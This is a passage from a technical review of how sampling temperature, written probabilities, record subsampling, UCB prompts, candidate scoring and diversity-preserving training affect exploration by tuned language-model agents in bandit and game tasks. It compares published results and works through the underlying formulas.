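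When both planets gave equal rewards, the models nearly always started with X and then tended to stay with one planet. At temperature 0, they chose one planet at least 80% of the time in 90% to 97% of runs, depending on the model. At temperature 2, Gemini's average split was exactly even, but the standard deviation between runs was still 36 percentage points, compared with the 5 points expected from tossing a fair coin each round. Thompson sampling wouldn't split every run evenly either, because early luck influences its choices, and staying with one planet doesn't reduce the reward when both are equal.

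Temperature still had a measurable effect in this bandit. DeepSeek switched planets after about 15% of losses at temperature 2, while the models generally switched after 1% to 4% of losses at the other settings. The softmax formula predicts roughly this difference for a single token, since an option with probability 0.15 at $T=2$ has probability 0.03 at $T=1$.

When X was better, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 stayed close to deterministic. Gemini did not:

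| Gemini-2.5, unequal planets | Temperature 0, top-p 0.5 | Temperature 2, top-p 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of the better planet | 98% | 65% |
| Switches after a loss | 1% | 51% |
| Rewards in 100 rounds | 74.2 | 50.1 |

Invalid answers explain at most 1.5 of the 24 rewards that Gemini lost, although Wang and colleagues blame them for the fall in rewards. These answers counted as failures, but they made up about 2% of answers, or two in 100 rounds. Gemini also chose the better planet less often, which explains about 16 of the lost rewards. The published figures don't account for the rest.

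Gemini's extra switching also looks like undirected noise. If an agent has seen 15 successes in 20 visits to one planet and 5 in 20 to the other, Thompson sampling would pick the worse planet less than once in a thousand rounds. Gemini failed to pick the better planet in about a third of all rounds.

*Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports that lower temperatures did not improve the models' choices in pilot runs and sometimes worsened them. The researchers therefore kept the temperature at 1 for the main task, in which the better of two options kept changing. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 switched options after 4% to 24% of losses, while people switched after about half.

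### What the fitted choice models can detect

To describe the strategies behind the choices, the *Rigidity* experiment fits a model from psychology. The agent keeps a value $V(a)$ for each arm, starting at zero, and updates it after reward $r$:

$$V(a)\leftarrow V(a)+A\,\big(r-V(a)\big),\qquad P(Y)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-\tau\,[V(Y)-V(X)]\big)} .$$

The learning rate $A$ sets how much the latest result counts. The inverse temperature $\tau$ sets how reliably the agent picks the arm with the higher value. It describes the agent's behaviour and is different from the temperature setting in the model's software. Wang and colleagues found low learning rates and values of $\tau$ close to 5 in nearly all conditions.

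They had capped $\tau$ at 5, however. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, an agent stuck on a planet where a quarter of attempts succeed values it at about 0.25 and the untried planet at 0. With $\tau=5$, the formula predicts that the agent stays with probability 0.78. To reproduce an agent that stays 97% of the time, $\tau$ would have to be about 14. The fitted value therefore ends up near the cap, and it would do the same if raising the sampling temperature had halved the true value from 28 to 14. This makes the near-constant estimates of $\tau$ weak evidence that temperature has no effect. The one clear exception was Gemini at temperature 2, where the estimate fell to 0.93.

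Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, fit a richer model. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who measured typicality bias.) For each arm it uses a Bayesian estimate of the average reward, $Q_a$, and the uncertainty of that estimate, $S_a$:

$$P(a)\;\propto\;\exp\!\big(\beta\,[\,Q_a+\varphi S_a+\rho R_a\,]\big),$$

where $R_a$ is 1 if the agent chose arm $a$ in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low $\beta$ means more random choice, a positive $\varphi$ means directed exploration, and a positive $\rho$ means a tendency to repeat. Zhang and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on a two-armed bandit of 10 rounds and on a four-armed bandit of 300 rounds whose average rewards drifted.

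One study compared low, default and high temperatures with the same prompt and found no significant shift in any parameter. The three "base models" in this test are in fact tuned assistants without built-in reasoning. The evidence for no effect is that the standard deviations overlap, but they could overlap even if temperature had a moderate effect, especially on the four-armed bandit, which had only 15 runs per model and prompt.

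Even so, if a model picked an arm by sampling one token from exactly this softmax, doubling the temperature would halve $\beta$ and leave $\varphi$ and $\rho$ unchanged. An arm chosen with probability 0.88 would drop to 0.73, and a change of that size should be visible. One explanation for the missing shift in $\beta$ is that much of what the fit counts as random exploration isn't sampling noise. If an agent always gives the same answer to the same record, but its answer depends on details that $Q_a$ and $S_a$ leave out, the fit treats those choices as random. The models in *CogBench* also showed "random exploration" at temperature 0.

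For two arms, Zhang and colleagues fit another formula, and Thompson sampling is a special case of it. Let $V=Q_1-Q_2$ and let $\Phi$ be the cumulative normal distribution. Then

$$P(1)=\Phi\!\left(w_1V+w_2\,(S_1-S_2)+w_3\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{S_1^2+S_2^2}}\right).$$

With Gaussian beliefs, the difference between two Thompson draws has mean $V$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{S_1^2+S_2^2}$, so Thompson sampling corresponds to $w_3=1$ and $w_1=w_2=0$. Flattening the choice probabilities shrinks all three weights by about the same factor, so it can't turn an agent that relies on the $w_1$ term, which doesn't depend on uncertainty, into one that relies on the $w_3$ term.

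In longer runs of 300 rounds on the two-armed bandit, Zhang and colleagues also estimated how fast the noise in an agent's choices falls as it learns about an arm. They assumed the agent adds noise proportional to $1/(k+1)^\alpha$ to the average reward of an arm with $k$ pulls. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 gives the best balance between exploring and exploiting in long runs. For GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash the estimate was close to zero, so an arm with a hundred pulls got about as much noise as a new one. For o3-mini it was above 0.5, which means the noise fell too fast. A temperature that multiplies the noise on every arm by the same factor does not change $\alpha$.

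These models chose more randomly than people by Zhang and colleagues' measure, while Wang and colleagues describe theirs as nearly deterministic. The conflict arises partly because the richer formula has a separate term for a habit of repeating the last choice, while in the simpler formula that habit can only appear as a high $\tau$. The behaviour differs less than these descriptions imply. On the short two-armed bandit, the models without reasoning picked the best-looking arm in 90% or 91% of rounds, compared with 89% for people.

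### Exploration outside bandits

*Large Language Models Think Too Fast to Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) reports that agents discovered moderately more elements at higher temperatures in Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players combine elements such as water and fire to make new ones. Only about 1.3% of possible combinations work. GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1 each played 500 rounds five times at each temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). GPT-4o averaged 35 elements and the larger Llama 25, both below the human average of 42.

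Pan and colleagues measured uncertainty about an element by how rarely the agent had used it:

$$U_e=\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_e+1}},$$

where $t$ is the number of rounds and $n_e$ the number of times the agent has chosen element $e$. After 100 rounds, an unused element scores 2.15 and one used 20 times scores 0.47. At higher temperatures, choices followed this score more closely. The models' preference for elements that open up many further combinations did not change.

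Reduced repetition could produce this result without directed exploration. An agent that keeps choosing the same elements favours low uncertainty scores. Choosing at random would remove that preference and so raise the measured weight on uncertainty, even though the agent still ignores uncertainty. Pan and colleagues' other results fit this reading, since higher temperatures reduced repeated combinations in the larger models and most of the new combinations failed. Random choice also does less harm in this game than in a bandit, where one failure is weak evidence, because a combination's result never changes and repeating it reveals nothing.

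Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, found no such benefit in computer tasks. They placed a file with the complete solution in the agent's working directory and counted how often the agent opened or ran it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the open model gpt-oss-120b came across the file in 81% of attempts and used it in 37%. The rate of use was almost the same at five temperatures between 0 and 1, but raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased it from 11% to 37%.

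The reasoning texts help explain why. In half of the attempts where the agent saw the file but left it alone, it never mentioned the file in its reasoning. In another 45%, it mentioned the file and moved on. A higher temperature varies the wording of a plan but will rarely add an option that the plan leaves out. This experiment provides little evidence about posterior sampling because following up an unexpected find is a different ability from returning to an uncertain arm.

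### Different words, same button

*Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering* (Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare, 2024) gives the clearest account of how token sampling can fail to change actions. In its experiments, the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, wrote a short thought and then pressed one of two buttons. The payouts were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and the two means were either 95 and 105, 99 and 101, or both 100. In each round, Rahn and colleagues generated 25 responses and drew the action at random from the valid ones. These valid responses also let them estimate the action distribution.

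In 65 runs of each version, the agent usually committed to one button after a few rounds. It did so even when both buttons gave the same reward, so the choice didn't affect the result. When the average rewards were 99 and 101, it often committed to the worse button. An agent in that version needs about 450 pulls of each button before the expected gap between their observed averages is three times its standard error.

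Raising the temperature did not significantly change this tendency, up to the point where the model stopped producing valid answers. To see why, Rahn and colleagues stopped a response after each token, completed it 20 times, and counted how often the model chose each button. In round 4 of one run, the choice became fixed gradually as the model wrote its thought, but by round 17 the model made the same choice whatever the thought contained. In the formula for the action distribution, a higher temperature spread probability over more reasoning texts $z$, but nearly all of them led to the same action.

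Their alternative, activation steering, changes the model's internal state instead of its sampling. At the end of each prompt they recorded the activations (the numbers that a layer of the network passes on) and the entropy of the resulting choice of button. If $z_t$ are the activations in round $t$ of a run, $\bar z$ their average over that run and $h_t$ the entropy, the steering vector is

$$u=\frac{\sum h_t\,(z_t-\bar z)}{\sum h_t},$$

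summed over all rounds of all runs. It points from the run's average state towards states in which the model was undecided. Adding a multiple of $u$ at a middle layer while the model wrote raised the entropy of its actions well beyond anything temperature achieved. Its thoughts also changed, with words such as "uncertainty" and "volatility" replacing "superior" and "maximize". A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect, and a vector from the button task also worked when the story was about slot machines. In DBRX, another open model, steering had a similar effect.

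Rahn and colleagues conclude that the model represents its uncertainty about what to do, which is not the same as uncertainty about the buttons' averages. They did not test whether steering raises the chance of trying a rarely pressed button more than the chance of trying a well-known one, and they report entropy and patterns of choice but not regret. The steered agent also committed later when the averages were 95 and 105, although about 20 presses of each button make it fairly clear which is better. Steering may therefore add exploration that is no better directed than noise.

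### When one temperature repaired calibration

An older result suggests that temperature can undo some effects of tuning when the answer is a single token. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that an RLHF-tuned model was badly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but a single temperature of about 2.5 largely corrected this. If the same temperature suited a two-armed bandit agent that names its arm in one token, it would raise an arm's probability from 1% to 14%.

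However, a temperature can correct a model's average confidence and still leave its probabilities for individual records too high or too low, so good calibration doesn't make a model a posterior sampler. Later results suggest that no single temperature suits every model. In the tests by Sorensen and colleagues, tuning worsened calibration in Gemma and Qwen but mostly improved it in Llama, so a correction that helps the first two could harm Llama. A temperature above 1 also can't help on tasks where a tuned model's outputs are already too varied.

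### Does the step explain the disagreement?

The point at which temperature acts explains part of the disagreement. In Arumugam and Griffiths's agent, a different set of sampled numbers can directly change which arm wins. In Rahn and colleagues' agent, different wording usually led to the same button. But Gemini named its planet directly, and temperature changed its behaviour more than any other agent's. Whether sampling can still change the choice matters more, as does whether the probabilities of the sampled text or token depend on how much the agent knows about each arm.

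The studies also covered different temperature ranges. Pan et al., Engländer et al. and Krishnamurthy et al. all stopped at 1. The hypothesis sampler was still greedy in many runs at that temperature, and in Krishnamurthy et al.'s experiments GPT-4 abandoned the best arm almost as often as at 0. Even 2 can be too low for a very sharp distribution. An arm with a probability of one in a million at $T=1$ rises to only one in a thousand at $T=2$ and reaches 10% at about $T=6.3$.

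A decisive experiment would use one model on one bandit and vary the temperature separately for the sampled hypothesis, the reasoning and the final answer. For the final answer, it would apply the temperature only to the names of the arms, so that values well above 2 could be tested without producing invalid output. Running the same tests on the base version of the model would show whether a given temperature makes the tuned model behave like the base model again.

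Each version would also get the paired records described earlier, in which an arm has the same average after 5 pulls and after 1,000. If a higher temperature restores posterior sampling, the agent should try the arm more often only when the record shows 5 pulls. If the higher temperature only adds noise, the agent will try the arm more often with either record.

The full runs would also have to be much longer than 100 rounds. Suppose one run in ten settles permanently on an arm whose mean reward is 0.2 below the best arm's. This adds 2 to average regret over 100 rounds, which is hard to detect in 20 runs, but it adds 100 over 5,000 rounds.

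Pan and colleagues could not set the temperature of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which always ran at 1, so its 177 discoveries in Little Alchemy 2 are not evidence about the effect of temperature. Experimenters can set the temperature of an open-weight model freely because they run the sampling themselves.

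## Other ways to get posterior-like exploration from a tuned model

Temperature can only reshape the distribution a model already has, but a program outside the model can also supply randomness. It can draw from probabilities that the model writes down, vary the record that the model reads, or do the exploring itself. Developers can also train the model so that its own samples vary more. To resemble posterior sampling, the randomness for each arm has to shrink as the agent learns about that arm.

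### Probabilities the model writes down

If a model writes "A: 0.86, B: 0.14" and a program samples from those probabilities, a sharp token distribution does little harm. The model can write the same line every time and the choice still varies. But the agent depends on the written probabilities being right.

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested agents of this kind. In each round, the model read the losses so far and wrote a probability for every action. GPT-4's regret mostly grew more slowly than the number of rounds and was in some cases lower than that of standard algorithms.

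In most of these experiments, however, the agent saw the losses of all actions after each round, even those it hadn't picked, so it never had to explore. Randomness was useful instead because the losses could change in any way from round to round and an opponent could exploit a predictable agent. Regret here compares the agent's loss with that of the best single action in hindsight.

A standard algorithm for this setting, follow-the-perturbed-leader, adds random noise to each action's total past loss and picks the lowest result. Park and colleagues prove that a model trained to predict the best action from noisy observations would follow this rule, if the prior and the noise are Gaussian and the model fits its training data perfectly. The reasoning is close to that of Lee and colleagues for bandits. Suppose each action's true loss has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $v$, and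 each observed loss $\ell_i(a)$ adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$. After $t$ rounds, a posterior draw for action $a$ is proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ell_i(a)+\sigma\sqrt{t+\sigma^2/v}\;\epsilon_a ,$$

where $\epsilon_a$ is standard normal noise. The noise has the same scale for every action because the agent has seen every action equally often. In a bandit, the arms have different numbers of pulls, so each needs its own scale. Good results with full feedback therefore don't show that a model can write the right probabilities for a bandit.

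Even with full feedback, the results were weaker in long runs. Park and colleagues fitted regret as a power of the number of rounds, over 500 rounds with random losses. The exponent was 0.85 for GPT-4o and 0.52 for follow-the-perturbed-leader. At 0.85, making a run 100 times as long only halves the average regret per round.

They also found loss sequences on which they couldn't rule out linear regret for GPT-4. In one, the environment used the probabilities GPT-4 wrote to set the losses, assigning 10 to the likelier of two actions and 0 to the other. If the likelier action has an average probability of $\bar p$, regret averages at least $10\bar p-5$ per round. An average probability of 0.6 therefore gives regret of at least 1 per round, so an agent that writes overconfident probabilities can have linear regret even when a program samples the action from them.

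The best-known prompt of this type is verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the typicality bias they had measured. The user asks for several responses, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. In creative writing, this raised diversity to 1.6 to 2.1 times that of ordinary prompting. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic data, but not on exploration. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the step that a bandit agent would need, in which a program draws one response according to the stated probabilities.

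Much of the added variety may come from asking for a list rather than from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured what share of a question's valid answers a model found when it could list up to 100 answers. GPT-4o found 92.8% when asked only for many answers and 87.2% when also asked for their probabilities. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. In a five-armed bandit, the list of arms is already known, so only the probabilities could help.

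I found no experiment that tests, on the same bandit records, whether written probabilities are better calibrated than sampled ones. Some tuned models can describe a distribution that their single draws don't follow, which is a reason to have them write the probabilities down. But in Krishnamurthy and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote probabilities that were too even, and that error adds up over a long run. If an agent always gives each of four inferior arms a probability of at least 0.05, and each gives 0.2 less reward on average than the best arm, the agent loses at least 0.04 per round, or 400 over 10,000 rounds.

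### A random part of the record

Instead of changing how the model answers, a program can show it a different part of the record each time. This resembles the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates uncertainty by recomputing an average on resampled data. Suppose an arm has $n$ results with variance $s^2$, and the program keeps each result with probability $q$. For large $n$, the average of the kept results varies around the full average with a variance of about

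$$\frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

At $q=1/2$ this variance is $s^2/n$, the same as for the bootstrap and roughly the posterior variance of the arm's mean. A greedy agent that reads a random half of its record therefore behaves much like a Thompson sampler. The randomness shrinks separately for each arm as that arm is pulled more, which a single temperature can't achieve.

The approximation can be reasonable even with very few results. In the earlier example, arm A has succeeded on three of four pulls and arm B has failed on its only pull. An agent that starts from a uniform prior and picks the arm with the higher posterior mean would never pick B from the full record. If it sees each result with probability 1/2 and breaks ties with a coin, it picks B with probability 7/64, or 0.11, compared with 0.14 for Thompson sampling. The ordinary bootstrap would redraw B's failure every time, but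 this method sometimes leaves it out, which returns B's estimate to the prior mean of 1/2.

Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, tested a method of this kind on text classification. In one task, the model assigned a bank customer's query to one of 77 categories and was told only whether it was right. For each new query, the prompt included each earlier correct answer with probability 0.1. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6.2% to 72.2% with no change to its weights. The Qwen and Llama models in these experiments were instruction-tuned, so tuning had not removed their ability to learn this way.

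A keep rate of 0.1 is low for a posterior draw. By the formula above, it gives nine times the bootstrap variance, and in the two-armed example it raises the chance of picking B to 0.38. The extra variance may help offset a model's tendency to repeat its favourite answer, but nobody has derived the rate from a posterior. Monea and colleagues justify the method on the grounds that language models are sensitive to changes in the prompt.

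They also left out all wrong answers, which makes the method less like a bootstrap. When wrong answers were included, the model still learned something from random subsets but not from the full record. Dropping failures is relatively harmless in classification, where a correct label always earns the reward. In a noisy bandit, it could lock the agent into a worse arm. An arm that gives a reward with probability 0.4 has about 40 successes after 100 pulls, while a better arm with probability 0.6 has about 6 after 10. A record of successes alone makes the worse arm look better because the agent has pulled it more.

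The method also can't help the model find its first correct answer. Until then, every subset is empty and exploration depends on the model's own sampling. When Monea and colleagues replaced the category names with meaningless labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B struggled unless the prompt began with one correct example per label. Even with these examples, Llama needed about 3,000 steps on a task with 150 labels before its accuracy rose noticeably.

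The models also learned well when the temperature was raised to 2 and the prompt included all earlier correct answers, although their accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering. The program allowed only valid labels as answers, so the high temperature couldn't produce nonsense.

String Seed of Thought is another way to vary the input. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes it as using random strings as a source of randomness. A random string contains no information about the arms, so the model would still have to work out the right proportions and apply them. A random subset varies more for poorly known arms, without the model having to calculate proportions.

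### Handing the uncertainty to a program

A program can compute the uncertainty exactly and leave the model to use it. In *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024), a program calculated each arm's average reward and UCB bonus and put both in the prompt. The model only had to add them and pick the arm with the highest sum. In other versions, the model saw five example runs of UCB or was fine-tuned on such runs.

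The tests covered 16 ordinary bandits with 5 or 20 arms, and two film-recommendation tasks in which the best choice depended on the user. Each configuration had 30 runs. An agent's win rate in the table is the percentage of its comparisons with other agents in which it earned significantly more. "Condensed" means the example or training runs contained statistics instead of a list of rounds.

| Method | Flash, bandits | Pro, bandits | Flash, films | Pro, films |
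|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of rounds | 27.7 | 45.5 | 0.0 | 7.1 |
| Averages and pull counts | 34.8 | 60.0 | – | – |
| UCB averages and bonuses | 32.2 | 59.6 | 46.4 | 64.3 |
| Condensed example runs | 50.2 | 56.4 | 60.7 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned on full lists | 65.6 | – | 28.6 | – |
| Fine-tuned on condensed runs | 28.3 | – | 89.3 | – |
| UCB itself | 90.6 | 90.6 | 96.4 | 96.4 |

In ordinary bandits, the UCB bonuses helped Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro no more than a simple summary of averages and counts did. The bonuses helped much more in the film task, where an agent has to combine results from different users to estimate its uncertainty. Adding the UCB values lowered the win rate for two smaller models, Gemma-2B and Gemma-9B.

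Pro still won far fewer comparisons than UCB did, although its prompt contained everything needed to reproduce UCB's choices. In the Bernoulli bandits, Flash with the UCB values had picked the best arm in 16.8% of rounds by round 1,000, against 65.0% for UCB. Schmied and colleagues described the same gap between knowing and doing. The program could avoid it by choosing the arm with the highest UCB value itself.

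Fine-tuning gave the largest gains, and some of the skill carried over to harder problems. After training on easy bandits with five arms, Flash had a win rate of 48.4% on hard ones with 20 arms, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summary. A good win rate doesn't show that a model has learned UCB's rule, since the model that Chen and colleagues trained to match UCB learned a different rule.

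### Choosing among candidate actions

Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *DORA Explorer*, leave the model's weights alone and change how the agent picks from its suggestions. The model lists several candidate actions. A program then scores each candidate $a$ from the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$s_a=0.8\,\tilde\mu_a-0.2\,\tilde\sigma_a^2 .$$

Here $\tilde\mu_a$ is the average log-probability across tokens and $\tilde\sigma_a^2$ is the variance, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The program then samples a candidate by softmax, with weights $\exp(\lambda s_a)$, so $\lambda$ acts as an inverse temperature.

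On the five-armed bandit with reward probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, Llama-3.1 8B had these results over 500 rounds:

| Agent | Regret | Suffix failures | Best arm chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 90.0 | 90% | 10% |
| Temperature 1 | 86.9 | 85% | 13% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 34.6 | 0% | 68% |
| Temperature falling from 2 to 0 | 37.2 | 0% | 70% |
| DORA | 28.7 | 0% | 70% |
| Greedy algorithm | 48.5 | 47% | 52% |
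| Thompson sampling | 25.7 | 0% | 74% |

DORA came close to Thompson sampling, but raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 gave about nine tenths of the same improvement. With only 20 runs per language-model agent, the difference between DORA and temperature 1.5 is less certain than the large drop in regret both achieved. At temperature 0, the model kept repeating its choice, which is worse than being greedy. The figures imply that two of the 20 runs picked the best arm in every round and the other 18 never picked it.

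DORA's randomness doesn't depend on how much the agent knows about each arm. In the bandit version, $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 40 on a fixed schedule. It is only 0.47 after 100 rounds, so the most likely candidate is at most 1.6 times as probable as the least likely. By round 250, that limit has risen to about 21 times. The agent tries everything early and settles later, and setting the schedule requires knowing the length of the run in advance. Rescaling the average log-probabilities also discards information. With two candidates, they always become 0 and 1, whether the original difference was tiny or huge.

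Gurjar and colleagues' method, DORA, lets a model playing text-based games decide when and how strongly to explore. In TextWorld, a set of cooking games, Qwen-2.5 7B's score rose from 31.4% with ReAct, a common prompt that alternates reasoning and action, to 45.4% with DORA. But in another set of games, Llama-3.1 8B scored lower with DORA (52.9%) than with ReAct (60.4%).

Raising the temperature hurt performance in these games, the opposite of its effect in the bandit. Llama's TextWorld score fell from 39.4% at temperature 0 to 14.3% at 1 and zero at 1.5, because the model produced more invalid or incoherent commands. Choosing uniformly from DORA's candidates also did worse than ordinary prompting, so varied candidates alone were not enough. DORA's scores for the candidates helped the agent avoid poor actions, but they didn't measure its uncertainty about the game.

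### Training that keeps answers varied

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, change the pairs used in DPO. Standard DPO often contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, builds each pair as follows:

1. The model writes many responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them.
2. A threshold separates a high-scoring group from a low-scoring group.
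3. The most unusual response in the high-scoring group becomes the preferred one.
4. The most typical response in the low-scoring group becomes the rejected one.

A response can count as unusual if the model gives it a low probability, if it contains rare words, or if another language model rates it as unusual. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss.

Lanchantin and colleagues tested DivPO on generating fictional people and stories, not on exploration. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 10,000 random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and a job. The average share of distinct values was 24.1% before further training, 8.5% after online DPO (which generates fresh responses during training) and 54.1% after online DivPO. When the model listed words for a story, DivPO produced 74.6% more variety than DPO but scored 6.4% lower on quality.

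Variety of this kind need not resemble a posterior. Lanchantin and colleagues want all good responses to have similar probabilities. Suppose arm A is best with probability 6/7 and arm B with probability 1/7, and the reward model scores both answers as acceptable. If responses count as unusual when the model gives them low probability, the training pairs favour whichever arm the model names less often, which pushes the model towards an even split. If the reward model instead puts B in the low-scoring group, training can push B's probability down further. Nothing in either case makes B's probability settle at 1/7. Spectrum tuning does aim at specified probabilities, though its developers haven't tested it on bandits either.

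*PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce different solutions on demand and reports that this preserves diversity during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Exploration in these tasks means finding other solutions to learn from, which is useful but doesn't require the model to return to an arm in proportion to its uncertainty.

Park and colleagues propose a loss function that trains the model to lower its regret on sequences where that regret is high, without labels for the best action. For a transformer with a single simplified attention layer, they prove that the best solution is a known algorithm with sublinear regret. Small transformers trained this way also did well on the sequences where GPT-4 had failed. The proof covers only full feedback and a very simple network, so it doesn't guarantee low regret for a large language model in a bandit.

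### Cost, access and regret guarantees

The remedies make different demands on the developer:

| Remedy | Does randomness or the bonus fall as an arm becomes familiar? | Extra cost | Access needed | Regret guarantee in a bandit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written probabilities | Only if the model writes them correctly | Slightly longer answers | Text | None |
| Random subset of the record | Yes, if it includes failures | Tuning the keep rate; prompts are shorter | Text | None proved |
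| UCB values in the prompt | Yes | A program that tracks the statistics | Text | Lost if the model makes the choice |
| Fine-tuning on UCB | Only if the model learns the rule | Example runs and training | Ability to fine-tune | None |
| DORA | No | Several candidates per step | Token log-probabilities | None |
| DivPO | No | Many scored responses and training | Ability to fine-tune | None |
| Program runs UCB or Thompson sampling | Yes | Very little | None to the model | Yes, under the usual assumptions |

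Entropic steering requires the most access at run time, because it changes the model's activations. Arumugam and Griffiths's posterior-sampling agent needs only text access, but it makes several model calls. In TextWorld, DORA used about twice as many tokens as simply prompting the model to explore, but fewer than ReAct.

A program that makes the final choice can also combine its own exploration with the model's advice. A developer could, for example, use the method of Jin and colleagues but let the model choose in the rounds without a Thompson draw. The method's guarantee would then no longer apply, because language models often pick an arm that doesn't have the best average.

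There is little reason to use a language model for an ordinary bandit with numerical rewards, but one could help when the descriptions of the options contain useful information. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (Berdica, Acero and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that asks a model several times to estimate each arm's reward and uses the spread of the answers as a UCB bonus. If tuning makes those answers nearly identical, the bonus almost disappears, even for arms the agent has rarely tried.

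On a film task where another language model judged the recommendations, asking about all arms together gave a regret of 35.6, compared with 43.2 for a linear form of UCB. When the reward was a linear function of numbers, the linear algorithm did best. Berdica and colleagues also ran standard bandit algorithms on text converted into numerical vectors. These algorithms matched or exceeded the accuracy of the language-model agents at a fraction of the cost.
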